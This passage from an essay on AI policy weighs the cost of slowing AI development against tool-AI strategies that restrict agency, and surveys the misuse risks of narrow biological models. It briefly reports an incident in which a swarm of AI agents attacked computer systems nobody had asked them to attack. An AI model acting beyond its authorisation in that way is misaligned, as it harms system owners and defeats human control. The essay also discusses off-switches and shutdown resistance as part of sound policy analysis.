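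If every benefit of advanced AI arrived six weeks later as a result, up to 6.9 million more people could die, assuming *B* is 60 million and tools prevent none of these deaths. To break even, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.08 percentage points. But a company can postpone one training run without postponing everything that follows. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling of this effect by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the median case, dangerous capabilities arrive only two to three days later because research at Anthropic continues during the delay, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

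If medical benefits are delayed by the same two and a half days, at most about 410,000 lives are lost, and the break-even cut in risk is about one in 20,000. Counting only the 15.6 million avoidable deaths, it is about one in 78,000. The loss of life from the delay thus seems small compared with the risks Anthropic hopes to reduce, but nobody can measure how much safer six weeks of work makes the world.

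Forecasters have also estimated the effect of longer measures.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining | 2–3 days |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | 2 weeks to 37 days |
| Waiting 60 days | About 2 to 4 months |
| Limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of computing power | About a year |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei has suggested that the law require 60 to 90 days. The estimates vary partly because they refer to different milestones. Lifland's estimates start with AI that fully automates AI research, while Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They explain that the effect is modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The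 estimate for the 15 percent limit comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) and assumes a January 2027 start.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about dangerous ones. Bostrom also thinks a late pause improves safety more than an early one. Even on the assumptions most favourable to AI, a two-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by 1.4 percentage points.

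In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives three reasons for not wanting a complete halt: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can make it safe. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States' lead over China is shorter than that, so a sufficient slowdown would probably need an international agreement.

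Anthropic's delay is close to the kind of pause that Bostrom finds most attractive, in which a leading company uses part of its lead to work on safety. Such a pause needs no new government powers and ends when competitors catch up. Bostrom worries more about imposed moratoriums, which could drive research into secret or military programmes or become permanent by default. AI might also advance dangerously fast after a moratorium if better chips and algorithms had accumulated during it.

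### What tool-AI proposals would restrict

One of the events that persuaded Amodei to slow down was an incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Tool-AI strategies address this kind of danger by restricting which kinds of AI are developed, and may allow other kinds to develop at full speed.

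Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, made an early case for tool AI in 2012. He criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. A general planning tool could do the same for any problem by finding the best action and explaining its likely results and the alternatives. Karnofsky expected developers to build powerful tools before powerful agents and thought the tools could help make the agents safe, and he did not propose banning agents.

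Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that people might be unable to judge a plan from a system much more intelligent than they are. People can have trouble judging advice even from ordinary models. In the Kano study, health workers followed helpful and unhelpful suggestions about equally often.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes the collection of AI services mentioned earlier. Each service has a defined task and limited time and resources. The collection becomes general because some services develop new ones when people need them. To find a drug, one service might search the literature, another predict protein structures and a third plan the chemistry, with people choosing among the results. Many services could outperform human experts, but none would need long-term goals of its own.

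In 2025, AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system called "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain the available data and estimate how likely each is to be true. Another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate the uncertainty of each answer. Developers would train the system to explain the world, without rewarding it for pleasing people or bringing about results. It could suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between theories, and people would run them. It could also estimate the chance that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance is too high.

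Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that AI systems are most dangerous when they combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would make developers of such systems strictly liable for harm, with lighter rules for systems that are narrow or passive. He would also cap computation at about 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. AlphaFold used less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation that the training cap would allow. The training cap would have to fall over time, because Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that pace, a fixed cap would after three years allow the equivalent of 23 times as much computation as when it was set.

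The October 2025 superintelligence statement would restrict only how capable AI systems can be. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which a broad coalition published in March 2026, calls for a similar ban on superintelligence. It would also require off-switches on powerful systems and prohibit designs that can replicate themselves, improve themselves without human control or resist shutdown.

The next table shows how the proposals would treat each kind of system in the earlier two-by-two table.

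| Proposal | What it restricts | Narrow tools | Narrow agents | General tools | General agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Agency | Keeps | Does not address | Keeps | Postpones |
| Drexler | Breadth of each task, long-term goals | Keeps | Keeps | Mostly replaces with many services | Avoids |
| Bengio | Agency | Keeps | Allows with a guardrail | Keeps at any level of ability | Allows with a guardrail |
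| Aguirre | Breadth, agency and ability combined, partly through compute | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps up to roughly human ability | Bans at human ability or above |
| Superintelligence statement | Ability | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps below superintelligence | Keeps below superintelligence |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Ability and some forms of agency | Keeps | Keeps if people can shut them down | Keeps below superintelligence | Keeps below superintelligence if people can shut them down |

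All six proposals would allow the mammogram reader, and all but Drexler's would clearly allow a language model that checks a clinician's notes. The share *s* for these strategies is therefore the share for all tools, with a middle estimate of 2.6 percent of avoidable deaths, rather than the 1.2 percent for narrow systems. Driverless cars would increase this share under most of the proposals.

The proposals differ most over Amodei's virtual biologist. Aguirre would ban it. The superintelligence statement would prohibit it only if regulators counted it as superintelligent. Bengio's design would keep most of its intelligence and leave the experiments to people.

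Requiring human approval would slow some kinds of research very little. If a cell experiment takes two weeks and a scientist needs an hour to approve it, approval adds 0.3 percent to the time. A million such experiments a year would need about 500 full-time reviewers, who would cost little compared with the experiments. In the GPT-5 project that looked for cheaper ways to make proteins, a person could have approved each of the six batches. Approval would slow mathematics or programming much more, because an agent can take thousands of steps in the time a person needs to read one.

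### Whether tools turn into agents

The best-known objection to these strategies is that competition will push companies from tools to agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent researcher Gwern Branwen argues that agents are more useful than tools, because a system that has to wait for a person is slower and costs more to run. Agents can also become more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own data, experiments and calculations learns more efficiently than one that passively receives them. Branwen concludes that companies that insist on tools will lose to companies that sell agents.

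Much of what has happened since supports this. Karnofsky's example was a map that leaves the driving to people, and Google's sister company Waymo now runs cars that choose a route and drive it. Developers first released language models as chatbots, then gave them software to use and longer tasks to complete. Training now also includes more than predicting text. The models that made rapid progress in mathematics learned partly by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, which is closer to how developers train agents.

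Medicine creates the same pressure to let software act without human approval. Clinical officers at Penda Health often did not follow good advice from AI Consult, so a manager might reasonably ask whether the software should change the prescription itself. In 2018 the FDA authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images, so even a narrow tool can operate without human supervision.

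The eye-disease system also shows the limits of Branwen's argument. It works without a clinician, but it performs only one task and has no further goals, so the worst it can do is misdiagnose eye disease. AlphaFold remains a tool after years of intense competition because chemists want a structure and have little use for a version that acts on its own. Narrow tools may gain some autonomy without becoming dangerous in the way Branwen has in mind. The argument is much stronger for general tools, since a developer can turn a language model into an agent by adding some software.

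Competition also doesn't make powerful agents inevitable, because laws can forbid profitable practices. Airlines could save money by flying with one pilot, and drug companies could sell more medicine without prescriptions, but the law prevents both. A tool-AI strategy needs similar rules in every country that can build powerful agents. A voluntary promise by one company would give the others an advantage.

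Bengio's proposal depends on the second part of Branwen's argument being wrong, or at least exaggerated. If a system that only explains and predicts can match one trained by trial and error, a ban on agents would forgo little medical knowledge. If the first kind falls far behind, the ban would also limit how good the tools can become. A direct test would be to train both kinds of system with the same computing power and compare how well they choose drug targets.

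### Dangers of narrow biological models

People can misuse narrow AI to cause harm. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues at the small drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals described an experiment with their software, which was neither general nor an agent. It normally searched for useful molecules and avoided toxic ones. When they rewarded toxicity instead, it generated 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX and new compounds that it predicted would be even more toxic. The team made none of them, and producing such a chemical takes skills and materials that software does not supply.

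Models of proteins and DNA raise greater concerns, because some biological weapons could spread. In 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used a model called Evo to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. Such viruses might one day treat drug-resistant infections, but the same method could be disastrous if someone applied it to viruses that infect people. Evo's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data, but the model is open, so a skilled user could train it further on the missing data.

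Most tool-AI proposals do little to restrict narrow biological models. The largest version of Evo 2 took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, several hundred times less than Aguirre's cap allows. It is also not superintelligent and does not pursue goals, so limits on systems that are or do would not cover it. A 2023 US executive order required reports on biological models above 10²³ operations and on other models only above 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

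General AI could make this danger worse. Narrow biological models are hard to use without training, which limits how many people could misuse them. In the Virtual Lab, GPT-4o chose and ran three such models with little human help, and an agent could do the same for someone with no expertise. Restricting general agents would reduce the risk from narrow models but not remove it. General AI might also help design vaccines and detect outbreaks, and Bostrom counts losing this protection as a drawback of a pause. If each year without it added 0.1 points to the risk of extinction, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by up to 0.82 points, instead of 0.72, to be worthwhile.

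The most direct protection is to control the step from a design to a physical organism. Companies that make DNA to order can check each sequence against known threats. In 2025, Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that some screening software missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. Screening protects against misuse of both narrow and general AI, but only if every supplier does it, and many countries do not require it.
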